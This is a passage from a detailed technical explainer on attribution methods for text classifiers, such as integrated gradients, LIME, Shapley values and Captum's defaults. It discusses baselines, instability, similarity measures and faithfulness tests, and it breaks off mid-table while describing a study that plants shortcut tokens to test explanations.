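Suppose the toy classifier gave the empty text a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, perhaps because it learned from a site where nearly all reviews are positive. The other three probabilities stay the same. The formula becomes

f(a, b) = 0.9 − 0.6a + 0b − 0.1ab

and the scores along the straight path are −0.65 for "not" and −0.05 for "good". They add up to −0.70, which is 0.2 − 0.9.

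The score for "good" has gone from +0.15 to −0.05, although the classifier's outputs for "good", "not" and "not good" have not changed. Both sets of scores are complete, with a convergence delta of zero. The first set explains why the probability is 0.3 below 0.5, and the second why it is 0.7 below 0.9. A reader who sees only the scores can't tell whether they are measured from 0.5 or 0.9. Leave-one-out scores would not have changed here, because they don't use the output for the empty text.

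Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that carries no signal and has an output near zero, so that the scores can be read as shares of the output. A two-class classifier can't have an output near zero for both classes, because the two probabilities add up to 1. A baseline with a probability of 0.5 for each class is neutral, but the scores then add up to the difference between the output and 0.5.

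The effect can be confusing with three classes. Suppose the flood classifier gives "information only" a probability of 0.80 for the baseline and 0.85 for the message about the trapped neighbour. The scores for that class must add up to the difference, 0.05. The dispatcher would see a confident prediction with almost nothing to explain it, because the probability was already high for the baseline. Showing the baseline's output next to the scores would make this clear.

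Developers have several baselines to choose from for text, none of them entirely satisfactory:

- **Zero vectors.** Sundararajan and colleagues set every number in the embeddings to zero. They admit that no real text looks like this to a network, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so that zero is the limit of unimportance. The argument may be weaker for later language models, many of which rescale embeddings to a standard size before using them.
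- **Padding tokens.** Padding is filler that makes short texts as long as the others in a batch. It has a place in the vocabulary and seems to mean "nothing here". But software often tells the network to ignore padding, in which case the network has never learned what to do with a text made of it.
- **Mask tokens.** Models such as BERT learn by guessing words hidden behind a special mask token. They have seen the mask many times, though usually among real words, and a text made only of masks is as strange to them as any other baseline.

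A token that is the same in the text and the baseline scores exactly zero, because its embedding stays the same along the path from the baseline to the text. Developers can use this to keep some tokens out of the explanation. For the baseline in the translation experiment, Sundararajan and colleagues left the markers for the start and end of the sentence unchanged and set all other embeddings to zero.

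If a developer doesn't specify a baseline, Captum uses zero. When the input is embeddings, the baseline is zero vectors. Captum also has a version of integrated gradients for a chosen layer of a network, and developers usually pass it token numbers, so the default baseline is token number 0 repeated. Token 0 is the padding token in BERT's vocabulary, but in RoBERTa's it is the marker that opens a text, which is an odd choice to represent a missing word.

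Other software can hide the choice. InseeFrLab's *Model Explainability*, a tutorial for a text classification library, shows how to turn on Captum's integrated gradients with a single option. It also suggests that a model is missing the negation in "This product is not good" if "not" scores low and "good" scores high. That reading is risky because the sign of "good" depends on the baseline even for the toy classifier, which handles negation correctly. It would be safer to run the classifier on "This product is good" as well and compare the two probabilities.

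### Probability or raw score

The developer must also decide which output to explain. Captum explains whatever number the model returns for the target class. For many PyTorch models, that is the raw score, or logit, rather than the probability.

In an image example from Captum's *LIME to Inspect Image & Text Classification*, a network's top answer is "television", with a probability of only 0.083, but the part of the picture showing the television gets an attribution score of 2.85. The score is in logits. A reader who takes it for a probability will be puzzled or misled, because no part of a picture can contribute 2.85 to a probability.

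For "not good", suppose we interpolate between the raw scores instead of the probabilities. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a raw score of 0, and 0.2 to −1.39. Integrated gradients then gives −2.22 for "not" and +0.83 for "good". The signs are the same as before, but the scale is different.

With more than two classes, the choice between explaining the logit and explaining the probability can also affect what a score means. If "please" raises the logits for "medical", "rescue" and "information only" by 1 each, the three probabilities don't change, but an explanation of the "rescue" logit would still give "please" a score of +1. A word that raises only the "medical" logit lowers the probability of "rescue". It would get a negative score in an explanation of the "rescue" probability, but zero in an explanation of the "rescue" logit.

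DEEL-AI's *Integrated Gradients*, from the documentation of a different library, recommends explaining the logits, the network's outputs before they are converted to probabilities. A text attribution library from FOR-sight-ai lets the user choose between the two and defaults to logits. Logits avoid the flat regions, which suits a developer who wants to see what influenced the network's output. Probabilities are on a scale that a dispatcher already knows. But a dispatcher asking why a message is under "information only" and not "rescue" probably needs an explanation of the difference between those two logits, which leaves out words that raise both equally. An explanation of the probability would still count such a word if it left the "medical" logit unchanged, because the probabilities of "information only" and "rescue" would both rise at the expense of "medical".

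### Ablation, occlusion and Shapley values

Captum's perturbation methods don't use gradients, but most still need a baseline. Feature ablation gives the leave-one-out scores if replacing a token with its baseline value has the same effect as deleting it. Replacing it with a padding or mask token may have a different effect, because the text keeps its length and the network still receives an input at that position.

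Occlusion slides a window along the text and replaces all the tokens inside it at once. A token's score is the average effect of all the windows that covered it. This can detect a phrase whose words matter only together, but it also gives credit to unimportant words next to important ones.

Shapley value sampling starts from the baseline and adds the real tokens one at a time in random order. It records how much each token changes the output, then repeats this with other orders and averages the results. "Not good" has only two orders. "Good" raises the output by 0.4 if added first and lowers it by 0.1 if added after "not", for an average of +0.15. "Not" lowers the output by 0.2 if added first and by 0.7 if added after "good", for an average of −0.45. In each order, the changes sum to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline, so the averages do too.

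A 12-word message has 479,001,600 possible orders, so Captum samples a few, each needing about one run of the classifier per token. Sundararajan and colleagues also speculated that the half-restored texts may be unlike anything in the training data and produce misleading scores. Integrated gradients is open to a similar objection, since an embedding halfway between padding and "trapped" doesn't correspond to a word.

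Captum's *KernelShap* uses LIME as a shortcut to Shapley values. It fits LIME's linear surrogate but weights the perturbed texts so that the coefficients approach the Shapley values. It uses 25 perturbed texts by default, which is very few for a message with 12 scores to estimate.

### Captum's version of LIME

The original Lime package has nearly every decision built in, whereas Captum leaves most of them to the developer. Captum's Lime class has its own defaults, while its more basic LimeBase class requires the developer to supply every part of the procedure.

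Captum's tutorial uses LimeBase to explain a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. The classifier averages the embeddings of all the words and passes the result through one more layer. It assigns an article about Olympic swimming to "sports" with a probability of 0.967. The ordinary Lime class can only replace a removed word with a baseline value, which would distort the average, and the vocabulary has no padding token to use as the baseline. The tutorial therefore gives LimeBase a function that deletes the words.

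It has to make three other choices:

1. The perturbation keeps each word with a probability of one half, independently of the others.
2. The similarity function compares the average embedding of the perturbed text with that of the original. If d is the cosine distance between them, the weight is exp(−d²/2).
3. The surrogate is a Lasso regression with a penalty of 0.08, fitted to 32,000 perturbed texts.

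The resulting scores run from −0.42 to 0.95, in logits. "Match" and "medals" are among the words that count for "sports".

The original package would have handled the same article differently at almost every step.

| | Original package | Captum's Lime class | Captum's tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Distinct word | Each input value, unless grouped | Each word position |
| Number removed | Any number, equally likely | About half | About half |
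| Removed words | Deleted | Set to a baseline value | Deleted |
| Distance between | Lists of words kept | Inputs as passed to the model | Average embeddings |
| Kernel width | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Surrogate | Ridge | Lasso | Lasso |
| Perturbed texts | 5,000 | 25 | 32,000 |
| Output explained | Probability | Whatever the model returns | Logit |

The defaults of Captum's Lime class, as given in its source code and documentation, are a poor fit for text. If a developer passes in token numbers, the class calculates distance from those numbers, which are arbitrary. Removing token 20,000 counts as a much bigger change than removing token 12, even if token 12 matters more. The weights given to perturbed texts also vary little. Token numbers are never negative, so the cosine distance can't exceed 1 and no weight falls below exp(−1/2), or 0.61. In the original LIME package, a text with no words left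 has a weight of 0.0003, so Captum's default explanation is much less local.

The choice of surrogate can make just as much difference. Fitting a Lasso to the four toy texts, with equal weights and the tutorial's penalty of 0.08, shrinks each coefficient by 0.32, or to zero if it is smaller than that. "Not" goes from −0.45 to −0.13, and "good" goes from +0.15 to 0, which removes it from the explanation. The tutorial uses that penalty for logits, which are larger numbers than probabilities. A developer who copied it but used probabilities would lose words without any warning.

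So two engineers can both use LIME and show the dispatcher different words. To reproduce a Captum LIME explanation, someone would need to know at least the perturbation method, the similarity function, the surrogate model and its penalty, the number of samples, and which output was explained.

### Infidelity and max-sensitivity

With so many choices, a developer needs a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Captum has two built-in measures for this, and a lower score is better on both.

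Infidelity tests whether the scores predict what happens when the input changes. Its formula is

infidelity = E[ (Iᵀφ − (F(x) − F(x − I)))² ]

where I is a random change to the input, φ is the list of scores, and E means the average over many such changes. Iᵀφ is the fall in output that the scores predict, and F(x) − F(x − I) is the fall that occurs. For integrated gradients, whose scores already include the distance from the baseline, Captum uses a simpler procedure. It sets some of the inputs to their baseline values, adds up their scores and compares the total with the real change in output.

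In the toy example there are three possible replacements.

| Replaced | Real change | Integrated gradients | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.7 | −0.45 | −0.7 |
| "good" | −0.1 | +0.15 | −0.1 |
| both | −0.3 | −0.30 | −0.8 |

If all three are equally likely, integrated gradients does better than leave-one-out, with an infidelity of 0.042 compared with 0.083. If the test only replaces one word at a time, leave-one-out does better, with a perfect 0 compared with 0.063. The ranking depends on how the text is changed, which Captum leaves to the developer.

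Max-sensitivity measures how much the scores move when the input barely changes:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖, over all y within a distance r of x

The bars stand for the overall size of a list of scores. A result of 0.05 means the scores moved by at most 5% of their size. Captum estimates the maximum by trying random nearby inputs, so it can miss the input that changes the scores the most.

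The *Captum* paper applies both measures to integrated gradients on six short film reviews, such as "It was a fantastic performance !". Infidelity is 0.00 for all six, and max-sensitivity is between 0.02 and 0.05. The infidelity scores are weak evidence that the explanations are good, because the test changed the embeddings only by tiny random amounts. An explanation that gave every token zero could get the same score. Its infidelity would be the square of the change in output, so a change of 0.05 would give 0.0025, which rounds to 0.00.

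The max-sensitivity figures are more informative, since they show that the scores change little when the embeddings shift slightly. But these shifts, of at most 0.03 in any number in an embedding, don't correspond to a change of words, so a dispatcher can't tell from the figures whether the explanation would stay much the same if "trapped" were replaced with "stuck". And an explanation that gave the same scores to every text would have a perfect max-sensitivity of 0.

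### Upkeep and language models

Captum is still in development, though new versions have become less frequent. Piwheels lists three releases in 2021, none in 2024, and one each in 2025 and 2026. Version 0.9.0 needs at least Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3, so a town with an older system may have to upgrade before using it.

The developers also retired Captum Insights, the part of the library closest to a finished product, after version 0.8.0. It was an interactive screen on which a user could pick an example, a class and a method and see the result. Anyone who wants to show the scores to a dispatcher now has to build a screen or find other software.

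Most recent work on attribution concerns large language models, which write text instead of choosing from a list of classes. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) introduced Captum's functions for these models along with version 0.7. The functions are also useful for classification. A developer can give a language model the flood message, ask it to reply with "medical", "rescue" or "information only", and use Captum to score the parts of the prompt by their effect on that reply.

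According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, Captum by default explains the logarithm of the reply's probability, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as one from 0.4 to 0.8. Captum can score the prompt with feature ablation, Shapley values, LIME or KernelShap. LIME and KernelShap can score it only for the reply as a whole, while the other two can also score it for each token of the reply. Version 0.8 added caching for the perturbation methods and more gradient methods for language models, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*.

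These functions also offer a better kind of baseline. The developer can write a template with gaps and give each gap a real value and an alternative. In the example from the release notes, the model continues a prompt about the personal interests of Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. The alternatives are "Sarah", "doctor", "Seattle" and "Washington". The score for "lawyer" measures the effect of using "lawyer" instead of "doctor", and the perturbed prompts are still sentences that a person might write. For the flood message, a developer could set "attic" against "garden". The score would then show the dispatcher how much the prediction depended on the neighbour being in the attic instead of the garden, which is easier to understand than a comparison with padding.

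## Why the same prediction can get different explanations

If the dispatcher opens the explanation for the message about the trapped neighbour twice, some of the highlighted words may be different the second time, even though the prediction is still "information only". This happens because LIME draws new perturbed texts every time it runs.

Explanations can vary for three main reasons: chance, a developer changing a setting such as the kernel width, or a small change to the text. For example, a second neighbour might report the same emergency but write "stuck" instead of "trapped", and the explanation can differ even though the classifier gives the same answer.

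| Cause | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | New perturbed texts in each run | No effect |
| Settings | Kernel width, number of samples, number of words shown | Baseline, number of steps |
| Small changes to the text | Can change the scores | Can change the scores |

Integrated gradients and feature ablation make no random choices, so they give the same scores every time for the same model, text and settings, apart from tiny rounding differences. Shapley value sampling and KernelShap sample at random, so their scores vary as LIME's do. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, groups all of these causes together as instability, but they need different remedies because using more samples reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of a setting.

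### New random samples

LIME estimates each score from a sample, so every score has some error, like the result of an opinion poll. Even a small error can change the ranking. Suppose two words would score 0.05 and 0.04 if LIME used unlimited samples, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the second word will rank above the first in about one run in four. If the screen has room for only one of them, which one the reader sees will depend on the run. A word with a score of 0.30 would rank above both almost every time.

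In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) measured this variation on tweets, descriptions of medical symptoms and film reviews. For each collection, they trained three related classifiers, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They then compared explanations made with the default 5,000 samples to explanations made with other sample sizes between 1,000 and 7,000. A similarity of 100% means the explanations are identical.

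| Texts | Average length in tokens | Mean similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 11 | 82% | 75.5% |
| Symptom descriptions | 29 | 84% | 72.9% |
| Film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 67.3% |

The film reviews probably did worst because LIME had to score many more words with the same number of samples. Length can't be the only factor, since the symptom descriptions did slightly better than the shorter tweets. Explanations became more consistent as the sample grew, but by less and less. Below about 4,000 samples, even slight changes in sample size made a large difference for the reviews. Burger and colleagues therefore think that an earlier study, which used only 500 samples, greatly overestimated LIME's instability.

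These comparisons changed the sample size as well as the random draw. Running LIME again on the same text with the same settings shows the effect of chance alone more clearly. On the film reviews, 82 to 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five, depending on the classifier, so nearly one word per explanation was replaced on average. For the symptom descriptions, 76 to 88% of the top three words stayed, and for the tweets, 87 to 93% of the top two.

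All these figures come from ELI5's version of LIME, and the original Lime package may vary more or less. They suggest that if a dispatcher runs LIME twice on the same long text, most of the leading words will stay and about one will change. A word that appears in only one of the two explanations is weak evidence about the classifier.

### Settings can reverse a sign

A setting can turn evidence for a class into evidence against it, even without any randomness. When all four toy texts counted equally, LIME gave "good" in "not good" a score of +0.15. Suppose a developer now gives the empty text no weight, because nobody sends an empty review. Only three texts remain, and the surrogate can match all of them exactly with an intercept of 1.0, a score of −0.7 for "not" and a score of −0.1 for "good":

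- "not good": 1.0 − 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.2
- "good": 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9
- "not": 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3

The score for "good" has fallen from +0.15 to −0.1, which matches its leave-one-out score. Neither number is a mistake. The first surrogate is a compromise between all four texts. The second fits three of them perfectly but predicts 1.0 for the empty text, where the classifier gives 0.5. The score falls gradually between these two cases as the empty text gets less weight, and it is zero when that text counts one-seventh as much as each of the others.

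The kernel width has a similar effect, because it determines how much the heavily altered texts count. If each of the four texts occurs equally often, LIME's weighting formula gives "good" a score of +0.12 at a width of 1, about 0 at a width of 0.5, and −0.10 at the default width of 0.25. LIME's actual sampling, which includes the full text only once, gives +0.22 at the default width.

Mardaoui and Garreau found such a reversal in a real explanation. The score of the word "came" was negative at a kernel width of about 0.1 but positive above 0.2. At 0.1, a text that has lost half its words has a weight of only about 0.01, compared with 0.50 at the default width. The narrow kernel's score therefore reflects how "came" affects nearly intact texts, while the default score also reflects its effect on texts missing many words. A reader shown the default explanation would see "came" as evidence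 for the class and could not tell that a narrower kernel reverses the score's sign.

More samples would make each width's explanation more precise, but would not remove the differences between widths. Mardaoui and Garreau consider the default width unsatisfactory in many respects. Without a principled way to choose a better one, a developer can at least try several widths and treat a word whose sign changes between them as having no clear direction.

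The baseline in integrated gradients can reverse the sign of a word's score, just as the kernel can in LIME. Versions of LIME that replace removed parts instead of deleting them also depend on the replacement. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) tested this on images by filling the removed regions with five plain colours or with the region's average colour. The different fillings often led LIME to choose a different region as the most important, even with more than 2,000 samples.

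### Small changes to the text

A dispatcher might expect two messages that describe the same situation in different words to get similar explanations. Burger and colleagues tested this in 2023 by replacing a limited number of words with words of similar meaning, while keeping the predicted class the same. On the film reviews, only 72 to 75% of LIME's original top five words stayed in the top five, compared with 82 to 83% when LIME ran again on the unchanged text. Changing the wording therefore displaced about half a word more, on average, than chance variation alone.

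That is closer to a worst case than to the effect of ordinary rewording, because the researchers chose the swaps that changed the explanation most. When they picked words and replacements at random, 78 to 84% of the top five words remained. For DistilBERT, the top five changed no more than when LIME was run again on the same review.

Individual explanations can change much more than the averages. One patient described a skin rash and joint pain, and the classifier predicted peptic ulcers. Changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" from third place to eleventh but didn't change the prediction. A doctor shown only the top five words would have seen "joint" in the first explanation but not in the second.

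In another case, a hate speech classifier flagged a tweet that contained both "thinking" and "think". Changing "think" to "thinking" moved "thinking" from fifth to first in LIME's word ranking, probably because LIME deletes every occurrence of a word together, so one score now covered the effect of two words. A content moderator would see a fairly neutral word at the top of the list because of a change in grammar.

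Some of the swaps changed the meaning. In an example from *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025), changing "play tennis" to "toy tennis" cut the similarity of the explanations to 28.9% and moved "tennis" from seventh place to first. But "toy tennis" is not a normal way to say "play tennis", and the classifier may have relied more on "tennis" in the new sentence, in which case LIME's explanation should have changed.

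This problem affects the whole approach. The researchers required the predicted class to stay the same, but its probability could still change, and so could how much the classifier relied on particular words. An overlap of 72% therefore reflects both LIME's errors and real changes in the classifier's behavior. Someone who sees only the screen will find the result equally confusing either way, but a better explanation method can remove only the errors.

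Integrated gradients has no sampling noise, so with fixed settings any difference between the scores for "trapped" and "stuck" comes from the text. It is still sensitive to wording, because the network receives different embeddings and may combine them differently.

Retraining the classifier can also change explanations without changing predictions. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two classifiers trained on the same data can end up with different weights. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) measures the effect on explanations using layer-wise relevance propagation, a deterministic method that passes the output back through the network to the words. In a simple task where one word determined the class, the explanations were almost perfectly stable across training runs. Shuffling the words of the training texts made the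 explanations slightly less stable, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one text. Sorting emergency messages is much harder than that task, so a town that retrains its classifier may well see larger changes.

### How similar are two explanations?

Any claim that an explanation has changed depends on a measure of similarity, and a different measure can give the opposite answer. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, showed this with a patient who reports a lot of heartburn, stomach pain, vomiting and a feeling of choking when eating. They changed one "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". These were the top six words before and after:

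| Rank | Original text | Score | Changed text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heartburn | 1.77 | heartburn | 2.16 |
| 2 | eat | 0.59 | choking | 0.35 |
| 3 | vomit | 0.35 | puked | 0.34 |
| 4 | choking | 0.26 | eat | 0.33 |
| 5 | feel | 0.17 | like | 0.11 |
| 6 | lot | 0.15 | pain | 0.09 |

Most people would probably say that the two explanations agree. "Heartburn" is far ahead in both, and "puked" has taken the place of "vomit".

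The Jaccard index divides the number of words that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. These lists share "heartburn", "eat" and "choking" and contain nine different words, so the index is 3/9, or 0.33. The index ignores the order of the words and whether a shared word's score changes sign. A weighted version gives more influence to words with high scores.

A stricter measure is the share of ranks that hold the same word in both lists. Here only the first rank matches, which gives 1/6, or 0.17. Burger and colleagues call this Kendall's tau, but the usual Kendall's tau counts pairs of words whose order has reversed. Their formula is harsher because one new word at the top can push every other word down a rank and reduce the similarity to zero.

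Rank-biased overlap also depends on order, but it penalizes differences less when the lists agree at the top. It compares the first word of each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, with the most weight on the early comparisons. If the first comparison gets half the weight, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, the six words in the table score about 0.74.

The 2025 paper applied these measures to the complete lists of words, then used them to count how often word swaps changed the explanations of tweets. An explanation counted as changed if its similarity to the original fell below 50%.

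| Measure | Similarity in the heartburn example | Tweets counted as changed |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Jaccard | 0.90 | 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap, half the weight on the first word | 0.75 | 40% |
| Jaccard | 0.72 | 88% |
| Same word at the same rank | 0.10 | 100% |

LIME looks perfectly stable by one measure and completely unstable by another. Some of the spread arises because each measure also guided the choice of swaps, so the rows don't all describe the same texts. But the heartburn column compares the same two explanations throughout, and its values still range from 0.10 to 0.90.

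Burger and colleagues attribute the 100% figure mainly to LIME's random variation, with the swaps adding little. The plain Jaccard index has a similar weakness. Burger, Walter and Le (2024) point out in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* that the index falls to 0.50 only when about a third of the words in the list have changed. Word swaps can't reliably do that without damaging the text. In one of their examples, a single swap turned "pain relievers" into "agony relievers", and by the strictest threshold the patient's text read "I ai strived taking over-the-counter agony relievers".

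The 2025 paper also tried giving partial credit for synonyms, so that replacing "vomit" with "puked" no longer counted as losing a word. Measured by the Jaccard index, the share of tweets counted as changed fell from 88% to 0%. With rank-biased overlap it stayed at 40%, and with the strict rank measure it fell only to 86%.

This makes headline rates of successful attacks hard to interpret. It doesn't undermine the 2023 finding that about one in six of the top five words changes between runs, because that figure is a simple count of words the reader would see. If a dispatcher sees five coloured words, a measure dominated by the twentieth word on the list has little to do with what is on the screen. The most useful measures are probably how many of the five words remain and whether any of them changes sign.

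### Fixed seeds and larger samples

The easiest way to get repeatable explanations is to fix the random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that LIME's training samples differ from run to run unless someone sets a seed. With a fixed seed and unchanged settings, the dispatcher gets the same words every time, and an auditor can reproduce them later.

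But a fixed seed hides the variation without reducing it. Another seed would be equally valid and might put a different word in fifth place. Running LIME with several seeds and recording how much each score varies would be more informative, though ten runs take 50,000 queries to the classifier instead of 5,000. The software would also have to show that variation in a form a non-expert can use.

Larger samples reduce the variation, but slowly. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. For the two words with scores of 0.05 and 0.04, going from 5,000 to 20,000 samples would reduce the chance of ranking them in the wrong order from about 24% to 8%.

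A wider kernel can also make LIME more stable, because more of the samples then have a real influence on the fit. Tan and colleagues found this on film reviews. But the explanation becomes less local, and a word's weight may change sign, as the example of "came" shows.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, let the software decide how many samples it needs. Their method builds the explanation one feature at a time. At each step it finds the two features most closely correlated with whatever the explanation doesn't yet account for, and tests whether the leader is far enough ahead that a new sample would probably give the same winner. If not, it estimates the required sample size as

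new sample size = current size × (required gap / observed gap)²

with both gaps in standard errors, and starts again with the larger sample. For 95% confidence the required gap is about 1.64. If 1,000 samples give a gap of 0.82, the method needs about 4,000.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on medical data, not text. In one test, they used hospital records with 600 inputs per patient, which is comparable to a long document, and explained the predictions for two patients 20 times each. With 1,000 samples, the top five inputs in LIME's explanations had an average Jaccard index of 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for the other. S-LIME raised these to 1.0 and 0.78, but it could use up to 100,000 samples. This is 20 times LIME's default for text and probably too slow for a dispatcher waiting at a screen.

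The limit on sampling is necessary because two words can matter equally to the classifier. If "attic" and "rising" do, no number of samples will establish which ranks first. In that case, showing them as equal is more accurate than sampling until one happens to score higher.

### Changing what LIME samples

BayLIME starts from an initial estimate of each score, called a prior, and adjusts it using the samples. If the prior for "trapped" is 0.2 and the samples alone suggest 0.4, the result lies somewhere between, and moves closer to 0.4 as the number of samples grows. When there are few samples, the prior makes scores vary less between runs. But someone has to supply the prior, perhaps from expert knowledge or another explanation method. If it is wrong, repeated runs will give similar scores partly because they all start from the same error.

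DLIME removes the randomness altogether. It groups the training data into clusters of similar examples, finds the cluster nearest to the input, and fits the linear model to the real examples in that cluster, so the same input always gets the same explanation. Zhou and colleagues point out that this method requires the training data and works poorly when few examples lie nearby. Tan and colleagues add that the linear model may not approximate the classifier well near the input. Text would make both problems worse. If no other message in the cluster contains "attic", DLIME cannot estimate that word's effect.

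GLIME still samples at random but changes which samples are likely to be drawn. Ordinary LIME draws many heavily altered samples and then gives them little weight, which wastes much of the computation. The version of GLIME closest to LIME draws lightly altered samples more often and weights all samples equally. With unlimited samples, the two methods would give the same explanation.

At a kernel width of 0.25, the image version of LIME that Tan and colleagues analyse wastes almost all its samples. It keeps each part of an image with a probability of one half, and a sample missing 10 of 20 parts has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The ridge penalty then dominates the fit and shrinks the scores towards zero. In one of their examples, two explanations of the same image had a Jaccard index below 0.4 even with 16,384 samples each.

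This problem is much smaller with LIME's default settings for text. Each possible number of deleted words is equally likely, so lightly altered texts are fairly common, and a text missing half its words still has a weight of 0.50. GLIME was also more stable than LIME when Tan and colleagues explained a DistilBERT classifier's predictions for 100 film reviews. But LIME's R² in that test was close to zero at a width of 0.25, which suggests that the test used weights like those for images. The improvement may therefore not be as large over the standard text package.

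### Stable but wrong

GLIME also shows how an explanation method can become stable by learning less. Its formula keeps each part of the input with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

where σ is the kernel width. At a width of 0.25 this is about 0.9999999, so nearly every sample is the complete, unaltered input. Such samples contain no information about which part matters. Every part would get the same score, and repeated runs would agree perfectly.

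This may explain part of GLIME's success on images. With 128 samples, its average Jaccard index for the top 20 parts was 0.95 at a width of 0.25, but only 0.60 at 0.5 and 0.49 at 5. The width that gave the most consistent explanations also altered the inputs least. For text, a width of about 0.67 would be more sensible, because it keeps each word with 90% probability and so removes an average of two words from a 20-word message.

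An explanation can also be informative and perfectly repeatable but still misleading. Suppose the flood classifier follows this rule. If a message contains "neighbour", the classifier labels it "rescue" when "trapped" is also present. If a message doesn't contain "neighbour", the classifier labels it "rescue" when "water" is present. The classifier labels a message with all three words "rescue" because of "trapped", and doesn't use "water" at all.

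The three words allow only eight combinations, so LIME can check all of them instead of sampling at random. If all eight have equal weight, the scores are as follows.

| Word | LIME | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| trapped | 0.5 | 1 |
| water | 0.5 | 0 |
| neighbour | 0 | 0 |

LIME gives "water" the same score as "trapped" because half of the perturbed texts lack "neighbour", and in those the classifier uses "water". Integrated gradients gives the same three scores if we interpolate between the eight texts as we did for "not good", because its path also passes through points where "neighbour" is only partly present. Neither result contains any sampling error, so a fixed seed, a larger sample or a deterministic method would still give "water" a score of 0.5.

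In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) criticise LIME and Shapley values using a rule of the same kind, but with numerical inputs instead of words. They prove that Shapley values can credit inputs that play no part in the prediction, even when the calculations are exact and the inputs are statistically independent. They report that LIME also struggles to identify the inputs that matter locally under such a rule.

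Deleting "water" from the actual message would change nothing, but the word would matter if the sender had left out "neighbour". Giving "water" some credit, as LIME does, is therefore reasonable when the question is about similar messages. The dispatcher, though, wants to know what the classifier relied on for this one, and might wrongly conclude from the explanation that deleting "water" would weaken the case for "rescue".

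## Whether the scores match what the classifier uses

LIME gave "water" a score of 0.5 in a message where the classifier did not use the word. This was easy to see because the classifier's whole rule fitted into two sentences. A trained network has no such rule. BERT, which most studies of faithfulness use, contains about 110 million learned numbers, and nobody can tell from them which words of a message it relied on. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem by testing LIME on classifiers simple enough to read, which are the classifiers that least need explaining.

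For neural networks, researchers have to test indirectly whether the scores match what the classifier uses. They may delete the words with the highest scores and see how the prediction changes, train a classifier to depend on a planted word and check whether the method finds it, or compare the scores with words that people marked as important. Each of these tests can pass a bad explanation or fail a good one.

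### Deleting the top words

If an explanation has found the words that matter, removing them should change the prediction a lot, and removing everything else should change it very little. Two common measures follow from this:

comprehensiveness = output for the full text − output without the top words

sufficiency = output for the full text − output for the top words alone

A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score. The toy classifier gives "not good" a 0.8 probability of being "negative". An explanation that names only one word would score as follows.

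| Word named | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 |
| good | 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 |

"Not" does best on both measures, as it should. But the comprehensiveness of a single word is its leave-one-out score for the same class, so no method can score higher than leave-one-out in a test that removes one word. Captum's infidelity measure has the same bias when it replaces one word at a time. More generally, a deletion test favours methods that compute their scores using the same kind of deletion.

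The test also goes wrong when a text contains more than one word that is enough to produce its label. Suppose the flood classifier chooses "rescue" if a message contains "trapped" or "attic", and this message contains both. Deleting "trapped" changes nothing, so an explanation that ranks it first gets a comprehensiveness of zero, even though the classifier uses the word.

Real texts often have this kind of redundancy. In *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) ran deletion tests on LIME, SHAP and their own method, FRED. For a DistilBERT classifier of film reviews, LIME's explanations covered 29% of the words on average. Removing those words lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.019, and keeping only those words lowered it by 0.001, so either those words or the rest of the review was enough for the same prediction. The drop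 after removal, called comprehensiveness, was 0.016 for SHAP and 0.020 for FRED, and differences that small are almost no help in choosing between the methods.

The test was more informative for a RoBERTa classifier of restaurant reviews. Lopardo and colleagues simulated removing about 13% of the words by replacing them with a placeholder. This lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.53 when the words were selected with LIME and by 0.32 when they were selected with SHAP. LIME evidently found words with more influence on this classifier, at least when removal is simulated this way.

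### Planting a shortcut

A more direct test is to make sure that the classifier relies on particular words. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) did this by adding an artificial shortcut to real training data. Classifiers also learn shortcuts that nobody added. For example, some film review classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "7 / 10".

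They started with three collections: short sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They added 20% more examples to each by inserting invented tokens into real texts and setting the label according to a rule. Under the simplest rule, one token determined the label. Under another, that token counted only if a second one was also present. Under the last, the label depended on the order of two tokens.

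They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rule by testing them on texts that all contained the shortcut. BERT classifiers trained on the mixed data were right at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 50%, which is chance, for those trained on the original data. The classifiers trained on the mixed data must therefore have been using the planted tokens, so a faithful explanation should rank those tokens at the top.

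The score is the share of planted tokens that a method ranks first, or in the top two if the rule has two tokens. The table shows the average score over the three collections for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text word by word.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
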